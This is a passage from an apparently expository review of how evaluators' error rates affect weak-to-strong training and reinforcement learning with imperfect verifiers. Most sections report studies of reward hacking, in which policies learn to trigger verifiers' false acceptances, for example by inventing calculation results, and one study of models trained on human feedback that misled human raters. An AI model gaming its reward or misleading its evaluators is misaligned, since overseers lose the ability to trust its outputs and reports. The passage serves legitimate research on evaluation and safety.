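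In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) instead measure the student, training a classifier to predict whether it already knows the answer to a question. If the predicted probability is at least 80%, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the supervisor's label, adjusted toward the labels of similar questions. The entries below show the share of the performance gap that a 14-billion-parameter student recovered.

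| Test | Small supervisor, all labels | Small supervisor, selective | Larger supervisor, all labels | Larger supervisor, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 46% | 65% | 45% | 71% |
| BoolQ (reading) | 4% | 15% | 18% | 41% |
| CosmosQA (everyday reasoning) | 21% | 35% | 21% | 45% |

The method needs no information about the supervisor's errors, so it would work with an opaque evaluator, but it does need answer keys for other tasks to learn when the student is right. Its gains over the best competing method were smaller than they appear in the table. With the larger supervisor on BoolQ, for example, that method recovered 40%. If the student is confidently wrong and the classifier doesn't notice, training reinforces the mistake even when the supervisor had the right answer.

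In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a supervisor on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs with 19 kinds of distortion, such as blur. For 11 of the 19, the student trained on those labels ended up worse than the supervisor. A student's ability to filter out its supervisor's errors may therefore disappear when the supervisor labels data unlike the data it was trained on.

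Their remedy, called RAVEN, uses several supervisors and adjusts the weight of each while the student trains. Training begins with the items that all the supervisors agree on. RAVEN then alternates between updating the student to fit the weighted labels and updating the weights to fit the student. Jeon and colleagues report that it improved on the best alternative by 55% on image classification, 57% on text classification and 33% on learning preferences. The most accurate supervisor usually received the highest weight, although the method had no information about accuracy.

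Li and Cai's example shows that no method of this kind can be right in every case, because two cases with the same unlabeled data can require opposite weights. RAVEN depends on the supervisors mostly being right when they agree. In the main experiments, the supervisors were copies of one model trained from different random starting points, and their agreement was evidently reliable enough on those tasks. Where supervisors share mistakes, as Kohli's nine judges did, the student would learn those mistakes in the opening phase and then give more weight to whichever supervisors repeated them.

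## What reinforcement learning does with an evaluator's errors

When a student model learns from a fixed set of labels, all of the evaluator's mistakes are in the data before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes the outputs that the evaluator judges, and each training step makes accepted outputs more likely, including wrongly accepted ones. The policy can therefore learn to produce more of the outputs that the evaluator wrongly accepts, and a mistake that affects few outputs at the start may affect most of them by the end.

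Researchers have studied this mainly in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a standard way to train models in mathematics and programming. Every problem comes with a reference answer or a set of tests, which a verifier uses to accept or reject what the policy writes. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization, repeats four steps:

1. The policy writes several answers to the same problem.
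2. The verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 if it accepts it and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The algorithm works out each answer's advantage, which is (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group.
4. It makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

If the verifier accepts two answers out of four, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A wrongly accepted answer gets the same +1 as a correct one. If the verifier accepts all four, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem, no matter how many of the answers were wrong.

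### Rules and models as verifiers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) came closest to directly testing a known-flawed evaluator against one of unknown quality. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, they compared answer-matching rules, whose errors are easy to describe, with language models that recognize more correct answers. They first ran the verifiers on a fixed set of 8,000 answers to mathematics problems. As the answer key, they used verdicts from GPT-4o, which agreed closely with human annotators on a sample of 1,000 answers. More than 99% of the answers the rules accepted were correct, but the rules rejected about 14% of correct answers on average and 22% on the hardest dataset.

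Huang and colleagues then used language models to check the answers the rules had not accepted. A general-purpose model with 1.5 billion parameters accepted 49% of the correct ones, and 68% of the answers it accepted were correct. Fine-tuning the same model for verification raised these figures to 62% and 73%.

The verifier used for training was a hybrid of rules and a model. The rules judged every answer first, and the model rechecked those that the rules rejected. The policy being trained was a model with 7 billion parameters.

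| Verifier used in training | Average score on six mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0 |
| Rules only | 55.0 |
| Rules, then the general-purpose model | 57.3 |
| Rules, then the fine-tuned model | 55.6 at best, then collapse |

The general-purpose model improved the result by 2.3 points and added 25.7% to the training time. Training longer with rules alone didn't close the gap. On general science questions, where the rules recognized only 47% of correct answers, the hybrid led by 3.6 points.

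The fine-tuned model looked better on the fixed set but did worse as a verifier in training. After about 450 steps, the policy's reward rose sharply, while GPT-4o's verdicts on its answers did not improve and later became much less favorable. The policy had found worthless answers that the verifier accepted. The hybrid design offers little protection against this, because answers the rules reject go on to the model, and the rules reject nearly all wrong answers.

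The fine-tuned verifier was not an opaque evaluator by ordinary standards, because Huang and colleagues had measured how many correct answers it recognized and how often the answers it accepted were correct. But they had measured this on the kinds of answers language models normally write, and the policy learned to write a different kind.

They also tested verifiers on 13 kinds of deliberately worthless answers. On one kind, the fine-tuned model accepted 35.0% of the answers and the general-purpose model accepted 21.7%. The policy never exploited the general-purpose model in training, and Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too weak to find that model's flaws. The 57.3 in the table may therefore not hold for a stronger policy.

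Discriminative verifiers, which give a verdict without first writing out their reasoning, were an exception. The two that Huang and colleagues tested accepted about 1% or less of the main kinds of worthless answer. When one of them served as the verifier in a training run, the policy's reward stayed within 0.004 of what GPT-4o would have given, and there was no collapse. The policy scored 21.7 on AIME 2024, a competition test, compared with 20.4 for the best hybrid in the table. This verifier was also more accurate on the fixed set than the fine-tuned model that failed, so a verifier can be both accurate and hard to exploit. However, the training result comes from only one verifier and one policy.

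### Answers that rules check badly

Rules work fairly well when the answer is a number. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) studied problems whose answers are equations, matrices, sets or piecewise functions, which people can write correctly in many ways. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on two datasets with three verifiers. The second column below shows how often each verifier agreed with human annotators on 168 difficult cases. The last two columns show the trained model's average score over several benchmarks, which was 13.3 before training.

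| Verifier | Agreement with people | Trained on mostly numerical answers | Trained on mathematical objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 6% | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| Small fine-tuned model | 83% | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| Large general-purpose model | 95% | 30.5 | 31.8 |

(The 6% exaggerates how bad the rules are, because the 168 cases were ones where the rules disagreed with a strong model.)

The choice of verifier made little difference on numerical answers but a very large difference on mathematical objects, where a team that kept the rule-based verifier because it knew its errors would have missed most of the possible improvement. The small fine-tuned model did even worse than the rules and left the policy below its starting point. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect verifier can do serious damage, although they don't establish whether the policy exploited the verifier.

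The large model had an advantage because it had also written the reference answers, taking the majority of its eight answers to each problem. Its judgments and the answer key may therefore share mistakes that a different verifier would not have made. But this can't account for the whole difference, since the policy trained with the large model also did better on AIME 2024, which has human-written problems with numerical answers. It scored 22.7, compared with 5.5 for the policy trained with rules and 12.5 before training.

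Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Yan and colleagues that suggests a rough threshold. Training with judges that were right at most 81% of the time left a policy worse than when it started, while training with judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved it. These thresholds don't transfer to other tasks, because a judge's accuracy depends on which answers it has to assess. So they don't settle the running example, even though A is right 80% of the time and B is supposed to be right 92% of the time. There are also clear exceptions. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, so the verdicts were right only 60% of the time. The policy still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% for correct rewards.

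### Random errors and the sign of J

The reversed rewards did so little harm because they were random. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out how random errors affect training. Let p be the share of the policy's answers to a problem that are wrong, and let σ be the standard deviation of the verdicts. The average advantage of a correct answer then exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ, and in their simplest model p changes at the rate

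−learning rate × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)².

The other factors can't be negative, so the direction of change depends on the sign of J. If J is positive, the share of wrong answers shrinks toward zero. If J is zero, the share doesn't change systematically, and if J is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. In experiments with a model writing Python code, Rad and colleagues reversed some of the rewards at random. As predicted, performance on new problems improved when J was above zero and got worse when it was below.

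The size of J affects only how fast the policy learns. With a J of 0.5, the policy needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier. In the running example, where the policy starts out right 70% of the time, J/σ is 1.24 for A and 2.18 for a perfect verifier, so A's policy at first learns at 57% of full speed. B's policy would start at 81% of full speed if all B's mistakes are false acceptances and at 84% if all are false rejections. If errors are random and B's 92% accuracy is real, B is therefore the better verifier, and the mix of false acceptances and false rejections hardly matters at the start.

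The split between false acceptances and false rejections matters more later in training. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, doubling the length of training eventually cuts the remaining share of wrong answers to a quarter, but only to half if it sometimes does. The theory therefore suggests that false rejections do more harm late in training, though Gupta and Joshi note that in practice false acceptances do more harm at the same J. In Rad and colleagues' experiments with a J of 0.3, policies scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 for correct rewards.

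Those scores also show that a policy may not catch up within the training a team can run. Many teams add a penalty that keeps the policy close to its original version. Its performance then settles at a level that depends on J, so more training steps may not help. Some models also tolerate much less noise than the theory implies. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4.

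Another result conflicts with the theory in the opposite direction. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a mathematics test from random rewards, whose J is zero, compared with 29.1 points from correct rewards. The improvement largely disappeared on a newer test, and models from other families improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about whether the model improved because it had already seen the test questions or because the training algorithm strengthened habits the model already had. Of the 46 training studies in the survey, 44 used a Qwen model, so some published evidence that imperfect verifiers are good enough may partly reflect the choice of model.

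### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

A policy can learn to trigger an evaluator's systematic errors, but it can't exploit random ones. Egashira and colleagues tested how systematic errors affect training. They trained models to add and subtract several decimal numbers, a task on which a program can check every answer exactly, and planted one kind of error at a time in that program. The table shows how often the trained models were right. Before training, the smaller model was right 20.6% of the time and the larger one 16.2%.

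| Planted error | Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | OLMo3 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts numbers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing one particular word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
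| Accepts any answer containing a different word | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The systematic false rejections did little harm, because the policy could learn to avoid them. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer in English, and at first nearly all the answers were in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese and the other found a way around the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual. But if a verifier rejects every answer to a whole class of problems, the policy can't avoid the rejections and learns nothing from those problems.

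The systematic false acceptances led to either a plateau or a collapse. When the verifier accepted near misses, it was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Most groups then contained only accepted answers, so their advantages were zero and learning stalled, though the policy kept the skill it had gained by then.

The two words had different effects because the policies adopted the style of answer that goes with each word, rather than just inserting the word into their usual answers. The first word went with ordinary step-by-step working, which was mostly correct. The second went with a style in which the model gave an invented result for a calculation it had not carried out. Rewarding that style trained the policy to stop doing the arithmetic.

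To predict which outcome an error will have, Egashira and colleagues define its conditional advantage. They take all answers that would trigger the error and average the advantages that a perfect verifier would have given them. The result is positive if those answers tend to be better than the rest and negative if worse. They then trained about 60 policies, each with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase, using a different phrase for each policy. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage became more common and led to plateaus. Phrases with a negative one caused collapse if they were frequent at the start and tended to die out if they were rare. Two phrases had almost the same slightly negative value, but one appeared in 12.8% of answers before training and the other in 5.9%. The policy trained with the first phrase ended up right 2% of the time,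 and the policy trained with the second reached 89%.

The verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how good the trained policy would be. A verifier that accepted near misses only when they were too high, or only when they were too low, made fewer false acceptances than one that accepted both. But it led to worse policies, probably because it rewarded a consistent bias in one direction.

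Calculating J for the triggering answers alone helps explain these results. If the verifier accepts every answer with a certain feature, right or wrong, J is zero among those answers. Once all of the policy's answers have the feature, correct answers earn no more reward than wrong ones. Egashira and colleagues also tried verifiers that accepted only some of the wrong answers containing the trigger. When the verifier accepted 80% of them, J among the triggering answers was 0.2, and the word that had caused complete collapse now caused a long delay. When it accepted 50%, J was 0.5, and the policy did not come to exploit the error and learned almost normally.

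Occasional use of a perfect verifier also helped. When it was used on every tenth step, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept triggering the error and learned to combine the trigger with correct work.

These were planted errors on an arithmetic task, but real verifiers have several weaknesses at once. Outcomes were similar across three random seeds, three training algorithms and a model with 32 billion parameters.

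### Tests that accept wrong programs

Some systematic false acceptances do much less harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied the tests that come with MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. Each task has about three tests, and some wrong programs pass all of them. A later project added about a hundred more tests per task. Zhang trained copies of the same small model on the same 250 tasks, rewarding one group for passing the original "leaky" tests and the other for passing the additional ones. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main comparisons and the criteria for judging them before collecting the data.

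After 400 steps, the policies trained on the stricter tests were ahead by only 0.20 percentage points on new tasks. The upper confidence bound on this gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. The policies trained on leaky tests earned 8.37 points more reward, so a team watching the training reward would have overestimated their ability. Throughout training, about 15% of the programs that passed the leaky tests failed the stricter ones, with no clear upward trend. Zhang examined these programs and judged just under half to be wrong. Most of the others had failed because the stricter tests were faulty or the task requirements were unclear.

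The structure of the errors probably explains why the policy didn't produce more of them. A wrong program that passes the tests for one task is no use on another, so there was no single trick to learn. In groups with both correct and wrongly accepted programs, both kinds got the same advantage, so training did not favor the wrong ones. In 12% to 14% of the groups with any accepted program, every accepted program failed the stricter tests, so the policy was rewarded only for those programs, but this share did not grow. The untrained models already made the same mistakes, and training appears to have preserved them without adding more.

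The result covers models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and fairly short training. Zhang later ran two other model families for 800 steps and again found no growth, although a moderate rise in one family could have gone undetected. An unplanned analysis suggested that the first model improved less on the kinds of task with leaky tests, but the effect was reversed in a second family.

Zhang also found a way to predict, with little compute, where false acceptances would occur. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang checked them against both sets of tests. Each task's share of wrongly accepted programs in this check had a rank correlation of 0.80 with its share during training. On tasks that the check flagged, 45.9% of the programs accepted during training failed the stricter tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

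### Correcting rewards with known error rates

If the team knows A's error rates, it can try to correct each reward as it would correct a loss. The corrected reward is

(verdict − false-positive rate) / J,

which gives 1.33 for an acceptance and −0.33 for a rejection. On average, a correct answer then earns exactly 1 and a wrong one 0. But group relative policy optimization subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation, which cancels the correction completely. With two acceptances and two rejections, the advantages are still +1, +1, −1 and −1.

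The methods in Gupta and Joshi's survey therefore apply the correction after that step. The backward version needs both error rates. The forward version needs only the false-rejection rate, which a team can estimate during training by sending about 10% of the rules' rejections to a small model. In a test with planted false rejections that depended on the answer's format, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gain over uncorrected rules was 1.2 to 2.8 points. The gain reached 6.7 points in another study, which used neural reward models and estimated their error rates from labeled data.

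Egashira and colleagues describe one of these corrections as effectively a change in the learning rate. That fits the theory, since random errors mainly slow training. A team might therefore get some of the same benefit by adjusting the learning rate, without measuring the error rates.

Gupta and Joshi also report a case where the correction failed even with the true rates. Zhu and Kang replaced some reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself had produced. This lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were, and the forward correction did not help. On such a question, the verifier rejects the correct answer and accepts a mistake that the policy already tends to make, so J is negative and the training signal favors the mistake. As with a corrected loss, average error rates can't fix this. Rechecking the reference answers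 was the only remedy that worked.

None of the studies in the survey tested either correction against false acceptances that a policy can learn to trigger. There is little reason to expect either to work, because if the verifier accepts everything the policy writes, all the rewards in a group are equal, and rescaling them can't separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Whether the policy can reach the error

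For reinforcement learning, then, whether the policy can find and repeat a false acceptance matters more than how often the verifier makes one. The frequency of false acceptances depends on the verifier and the set of answers, but whether the policy can exploit them also depends on the policy. In experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe, Llama-3.1-8B learned little or no cheating even after training on examples that contained some, while two Qwen models of similar size began to cheat within 100 steps. Chance also matters. Five of ten runs with the same judge and the same mathematics problems collapsed, although the runs differed only in their random seed.

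A team can find out some of this before training by having the policy write several answers to each problem, running the evaluator on them, and comparing the verdicts with an answer key. It can then check what the false acceptances have in common, how often the policy already writes answers of that kind, and whether those answers tend to be right or wrong. The last two predicted plateau or collapse in Egashira and colleagues' tests. This check takes far less work than mapping the full error pattern, but it can miss rare exploits. Each phrase in those tests appeared in 5% to 15% of answers at the start, so the results are little evidence about an exploit that the policy initially produces once in 10,000 answers.

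We can't answer these questions from A's two error rates. If the 60 wrong outputs that A accepts per thousand are scattered over many tasks and have nothing in common, they would probably do as little harm as the leaky tests did. But if A accepts them all because of a feature that the policy can add to any answer, A's false-positive rate could rise from 20% to nearly 100%. Wrong answers with that feature would then earn more reward than honest work, because A accepts only 80% of correct answers.

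In reinforcement learning, knowing the direction of an evaluator's errors is more useful than knowing its accuracy. A verifier that almost never accepts a wrong answer, such as the rules in Huang and colleagues' study, gives the policy little to exploit, and its false rejections usually slow training or slightly lower final accuracy. This is the strongest argument for using a characterized evaluator in reinforcement learning, but it is weaker for tasks like Aggarwal and colleagues' mathematical objects, where the rules reject so many correct answers that the policy learns little. If the team could establish that B's only errors are rejections of correct answers, B would be both the safer and the more accurate choice.

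## When measured error rates stop holding

A team that measures A once will probably use the two rates for months, on outputs from newer systems. Suppose that in the meantime A's false-positive rate rises from 20% to 30% and nobody notices. If the system under test is still right 70% of the time, A now accepts 560 correct outputs and 90 wrong ones per thousand, or 65%. With the old rates, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives

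(0.65 − 0.20) / 0.6 = 0.75.

The system appears to have improved by 5 points when it has not improved. The error equals the change in the false-positive rate times the share of wrong outputs, divided by the old J (0.10 × 0.3/0.6). An equal change in the true-positive rate causes a larger error here because most outputs are correct. If that rate fell from 80% to 70% instead, the estimate would be 58%.

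With 10,000 verdicts, and 4,000 labeled items behind the old rates, the 95% interval around the estimate of 75% runs from about 72% to 78%, which doesn't reveal the problem. The correction also no longer helps, since A's raw figure is 5 points too low and its corrected figure is 5 points too high. Even so, B's raw figure could be off by 8 points, and A's error stays below that until its false-positive rate passes 36%. B's 92% may also be out of date.

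Error rates can change because the items get harder, the mix of outputs changes, a developer trains the system against the evaluator, or the evaluator changes.

### Harder questions and different outputs

A's average error rates can change even if A judges each output exactly as before, because the mix of outputs can change. In the earlier example, where A was usually wrong about outputs in an unusual format, A's overall error rate would rise from 20% to 30% if the next system used that format twice as often. B's error rate may rise too, but it was never measured, so a new mix mainly removes the advantage of knowing A's error rates. A team that measured A separately for each format can keep that advantage without new labels by counting the formats in the new outputs and reweighting the old rates.

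*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how a judge's error rates depend on the question and on the system that answers it. Each of 15 language models judged answers from all 15, without seeing a reference answer, on 2,347 mathematics problems and about 2,100 questions on general knowledge and reasoning. The judges rejected more correct answers on harder problems. Gupta and Joshi report that the judges in this study rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. The judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, and their own solutions to hard problems were often wrong. Harder questions therefore lead both A and B to reject more correct answers if both are judges that work without a reference answer.

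How often a judge caught wrong answers depended on which model had written them, but not consistently on difficulty. In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B, a stronger model, so its false-positive rate more than doubled. Weaker models' wrong answers more often had surface errors, such as self-contradictions, while stronger models tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

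A difference that large makes old error rates useless. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of correct answers from both models, and a team measures the judge's error rates on Llama's answers. If the team uses those rates to correct the judge's scores for a system like Qwen3-32B that is right 70% of the time, the corrected accuracy estimate is 94%.

Gupta and Joshi cite the fall from 0.68 to 0.17 as evidence that a verifier's errors shift as the policy improves. But the figures are for two different models, so the fall shows what can happen when a team switches to another system and only suggests what happens as one model improves. The judge and the stronger model also come from the same family, which could make their mistakes more alike. Shared family can't fully explain the fall, though, because Zhou and colleagues found the same trend for nearly all their judges in all three subject areas.

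A rule that compares the final answer with a reference should be less vulnerable, since it ignores how convincing the reasoning is. Gupta and Joshi regard drift in such checkers as a hypothesis. *TinyV* (2025) reports that one rule-based checker wrongly rejected about 20% of all the policy's answers on average, and that this share stayed high throughout training. The share of problems with at least one wrong rejection rose to about half, but that share is cumulative, so it could not fall.

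### One set of rates for several systems

Many comparisons of AI systems depend on the evaluator having the same error rates for each system. A team measures these rates once, on one system's outputs, and uses them to correct every system's score. This takes fewer labels, and it works if the evaluator's verdicts depend only on whether an output is correct.

When the assumption fails, comparisons suffer most. If two systems share one false-positive rate and one J, the false-positive rate cancels out of the difference between them:

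corrected difference = raw difference / J.

As long as J is positive, the correction can't change which system is ahead. If the raw verdicts rank the two systems wrongly, the correction enlarges the error.

This happened with the biology questions in Fiedler's study, where the better model, Gemma 3, scored 12.7 points below the other model on the judge's raw verdicts. The judge's J was 0.38 on the other model's answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3's. Correcting both scores with one set of error rates increased Gemma 3's deficit to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. With a second judge, the deficit grew from 11.5 points to 21.8.

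On mathematics questions, the two models were 0.3 points apart, and neither judge's J differed detectably between them. With shared rates, Gemma 3 still appeared to be behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. Finding no significant difference in J is therefore not enough to justify sharing the rates.

Fiedler recommends measuring J on each system before sharing. This requires labeled outputs from every system, which sharing was supposed to avoid, although the team can save labels later if the rates prove stable for that judge and those systems. Until someone has checked that the rates are stable, A has lost its main measurement advantage over B, needing fewer labels.

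### Systems trained against the evaluator

Training shifts a model's outputs toward what the evaluator rewards, so the evaluator's error rate can rise even if its verdict on any given output stays the same. An extreme case is a policy that serves as its own evaluator. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 mathematics problems without an answer key. The model answered each problem several times and earned a reward for every answer that matched the most common one. The researchers then checked how often these rewards agreed with those based on the correct answers.

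Gupta and Joshi report that that agreement fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 in about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. Suppose all eight answers to a problem are wrong and three of them agree. The vote accepts those three and rejects the other five, so it is right about five of the eight. Once training has taught the policy to give the popular answer every time, the vote accepts all eight and is right about none. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct.

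Early in training, the vote worked as well as an answer key. Adjusting the training settings only delayed the policy's collapse, which came after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings. Larger votes, though statistically more reliable, made the policy collapse sooner, within 220 steps with 16 answers per problem and within 180 with 32.

An evaluator separate from the policy can also drift. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions. A judge checked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for that question, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria the judge credited. Before training, the weaker of two judges, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority of a panel of three leading models on 82.9% of the criteria.

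Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria that the judge credited but had not credited at the previous check. They counted a credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it. With the weak judge, the share of wrong credits rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and, in a similar run, from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger judge, the share showed no upward trend and stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

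These figures cover only new credits, so they aren't false-positive rates. The share could rise because the policy stops making real improvements, even if the judge wrongly credits as many criteria as before. But the weak judge's rewards also kept climbing after the panel's leveled off, which suggests wrong credits became more common overall. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. The kinds of mistake stayed in roughly the same proportions throughout, so a team that knew only what kinds of error the judge made would have missed the change.

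Error rates don't always drift during training, as the stronger judge shows. The share of wrongly accepted programs didn't clearly grow in Zhang's experiments with leaky tests either. But a good J before training guarantees little because, as Rad and colleagues point out, both error rates may change during training, and the direction of learning at any moment depends on J at that moment.

This kind of drift does more harm to whichever evaluator supplies the reward. A's measured rates go out of date if the team trains on A's verdicts, and so does B's 92% if the team trains on B's. Keeping A out of training may help preserve its rates, but not if A makes the same mistakes as the evaluator that supplies the reward.

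### Human raters after training

The best-known evidence of this problem with human evaluators comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, using automatic rewards designed to imitate human approval. Then 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The readers had three minutes per answer, and the students had ten minutes per program.

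| Task and reward used in training | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, general user preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. The false-positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase. The raters didn't put in less effort either. The readers used their full three minutes in both cases, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. None of these people had supplied the training reward. An evaluator can therefore become less reliable because a system was trained against something similar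 to it.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute the result. They reviewed the code and found major bugs that, in their view, made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit, and could account for much of the effect. After fixing the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead people.

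The criticism is serious, but it concerns how the models came to write misleading answers. The raters did accept far more wrong outputs from one version of a model than from another, so the study is still evidence that a rater's error rate on one system may not hold for the next. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary training causes such a change.

Two later studies point in the same direction, though neither repeats the comparison of raters' false-positive rates before and after training. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), the share of responses with a top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80% after training on human feedback, and four kinds of misleading language became more common in a simulated marketplace. In *RLHS* (2025), people rated a shopping assistant immediately and again after learning more about how their purchase had turned out. Ratings dropped for assistants trained on immediate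 feedback but showed no detectable drop for those trained on simulated hindsight.

### When the evaluator itself changes

An evaluator can also change while the outputs it evaluates stay the same. A company may update the model behind a judge, or a team may rewrite the judge's instructions. A rule changes only when somebody edits its settings, but small edits can matter. Gupta and Joshi report that the step that extracts the final answer from a response can by itself shift mathematics scores by up to 10 points.

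The error rates of human evaluation can change when the evaluator tires or someone else takes over. In the toxicity data described earlier, replacing one rater with the other would raise the false-positive rate from 7% to 20% while leaving accuracy about the same.

This kind of change affects only the evaluator that changed, so an update to A makes A's error rates unknown but doesn't affect B. It is also the easiest to repair, because the old answer key is still valid. As Fiedler notes, a team can run the new judge on the labeled outputs it already has. New raters can judge the stored outputs too, but the same rater can't usefully judge them repeatedly. Wen and colleagues showed each rater a question only once because people may do better the second time. A team that wants to monitor tired raters therefore needs a steady supply of new items with known answers.

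### What it costs to keep rates current

How much new work is necessary depends on what has changed.

| What changed | What the team can still use | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Items are harder | Rates for each level of difficulty, if it measured them | Label outputs at levels it has not measured |
| Mix of outputs | Rates for each kind of output, if it measured them | Count the kinds in the new outputs, and label any new kinds |
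| System trained against the evaluator | Possibly none of the old rates | Label current outputs, several times during training |
| Evaluator | The labeled outputs | Run the new evaluator on them |

Recording the date when error rates were measured takes almost no effort. The record should also include the versions of the evaluator and the system, the evaluator's settings, and the items used. Gupta and Joshi recommend that training studies report a verifier's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. These two measurements would show whether the rates had changed, but not when.

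Repeated checks require many labels. To have an 80% chance of noticing that A's false-positive rate has risen from 20% to 30%, a team needs about 140 wrong outputs. If 30% of outputs are wrong, it has to label about 460 outputs per check, or 24,000 a year with weekly checks. If only 2% are wrong, each check takes about 7,000 labels.

These labels also weaken the case for A. If the 460 outputs are a random sample from the current system and B is still 92% accurate, prediction-powered inference would give a standard error of about 1.2 points with B's verdicts, 1.8 with A's and 2.1 with the labels alone. A's known error rates are most useful between checks, or when the team can update them by reweighting or by rerunning A on stored outputs.

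A panel of models can replace human labelers, as it did for Mahmoud and colleagues, but three leading models then have to judge every criterion at every check. The panel is also imperfect, since its members agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with one another.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no evaluator. The policy writes ten answers to each of 300 questions with the rubric in view, and the researchers calculate how much less likely it would have been to write those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to do what the rubric asks. In four training runs, how far it had shrunk correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, while the judge's own reward rose almost to the end. A team could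 use this signal to decide when to stop training, but it would still need labels to update A's error rates.

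## Auditing and combining evaluators

A team may not have to choose between A and B. It can measure B's unknown errors, or use both evaluators if it has them. Both options require enough answer keys.

### What it costs to characterize B

Estimating B's overall error rate to within 2 percentage points takes about 700 keys, by the formula given earlier. If an expert needs 15 minutes per key, that is about 175 hours, or a month of one person's work, unless the team can reuse the items it used to measure A.

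Suppose the team audits 707 outputs, of which 495 are correct and 212 are wrong, and finds that B accepts 90% of the correct ones and 3.3% of the wrong ones. The margins of error for these rates are 2.6 and 2.4 percentage points, respectively. B's accuracy is 92%, as the team believed.

| | A | B after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted, per 1,000 outputs | 560 | 630 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, per 1,000 outputs | 60 | 10 |
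| J | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Outputs needed for a standard error of 1 point, if the rates were exact | 6,500 | 3,100 |
| Keys behind the rates | 4,000 | 707 |
| Standard error due to those keys | 1.1 points | 1.2 points |

B now needs fewer than half as many outputs as A for the same precision, and this would be true no matter how its mistakes were split. Because B's J is larger, its 707 keys also give nearly the same precision as A's 4,000. Before the audit, the team knew only that B, used as a gate, would let through between 0 and 80 wrong outputs. It now expects about 10. The audit could also have shown that B is worse than A. Either way, the team would avoid getting locked into a familiar source, as people sometimes do.

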